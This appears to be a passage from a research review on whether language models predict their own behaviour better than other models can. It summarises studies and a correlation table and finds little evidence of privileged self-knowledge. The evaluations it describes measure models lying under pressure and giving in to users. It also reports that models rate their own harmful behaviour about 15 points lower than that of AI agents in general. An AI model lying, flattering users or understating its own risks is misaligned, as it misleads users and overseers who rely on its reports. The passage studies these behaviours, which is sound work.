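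Two studies that trained models to forecast the effects of changes to a prompt found little sign of privileged access. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict both themselves and each other, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Zeng and colleagues improved self-prediction in three model families but found that models had no consistent advantage in predicting themselves. Stronger models also make simple mistakes. In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.5 predicted that a misleading sentence would not change its answer to a sum, but the sentence changed the answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten runs.

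Blandfort and Pawar (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Strangers to Themselves*. They tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure and giving in to users. For each evaluation, they correlated the predicted and measured rates of the behaviour across many situations.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
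|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same model, shown the questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
| Average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The last two rows have an advantage because averaging over several models cancels some of their individual errors. The fairest comparison is between the second and third rows, where the same model answers the same questions. Asking the model about itself brought no benefit. The largest models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but not at identifying how they themselves differ.

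The averages include evaluations on which most models behave alike, where self-knowledge could add little. Models differed most on three evaluations, one of demographic bias and two of agents following policies. On the bias evaluation, questions about the model itself and questions about AI agents in general predicted its behaviour equally well. On the agent evaluations, questions about the model itself did better, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.22 against −0.09 and 0.02. But other models' answers about themselves predicted the model's behaviour about as well as its own answers did, so even this difference is poor evidence of privileged access.

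The one consistent effect of asking about the model itself was that models predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Self-prediction therefore has its own answer bias, even though nobody has altered the model's activations.
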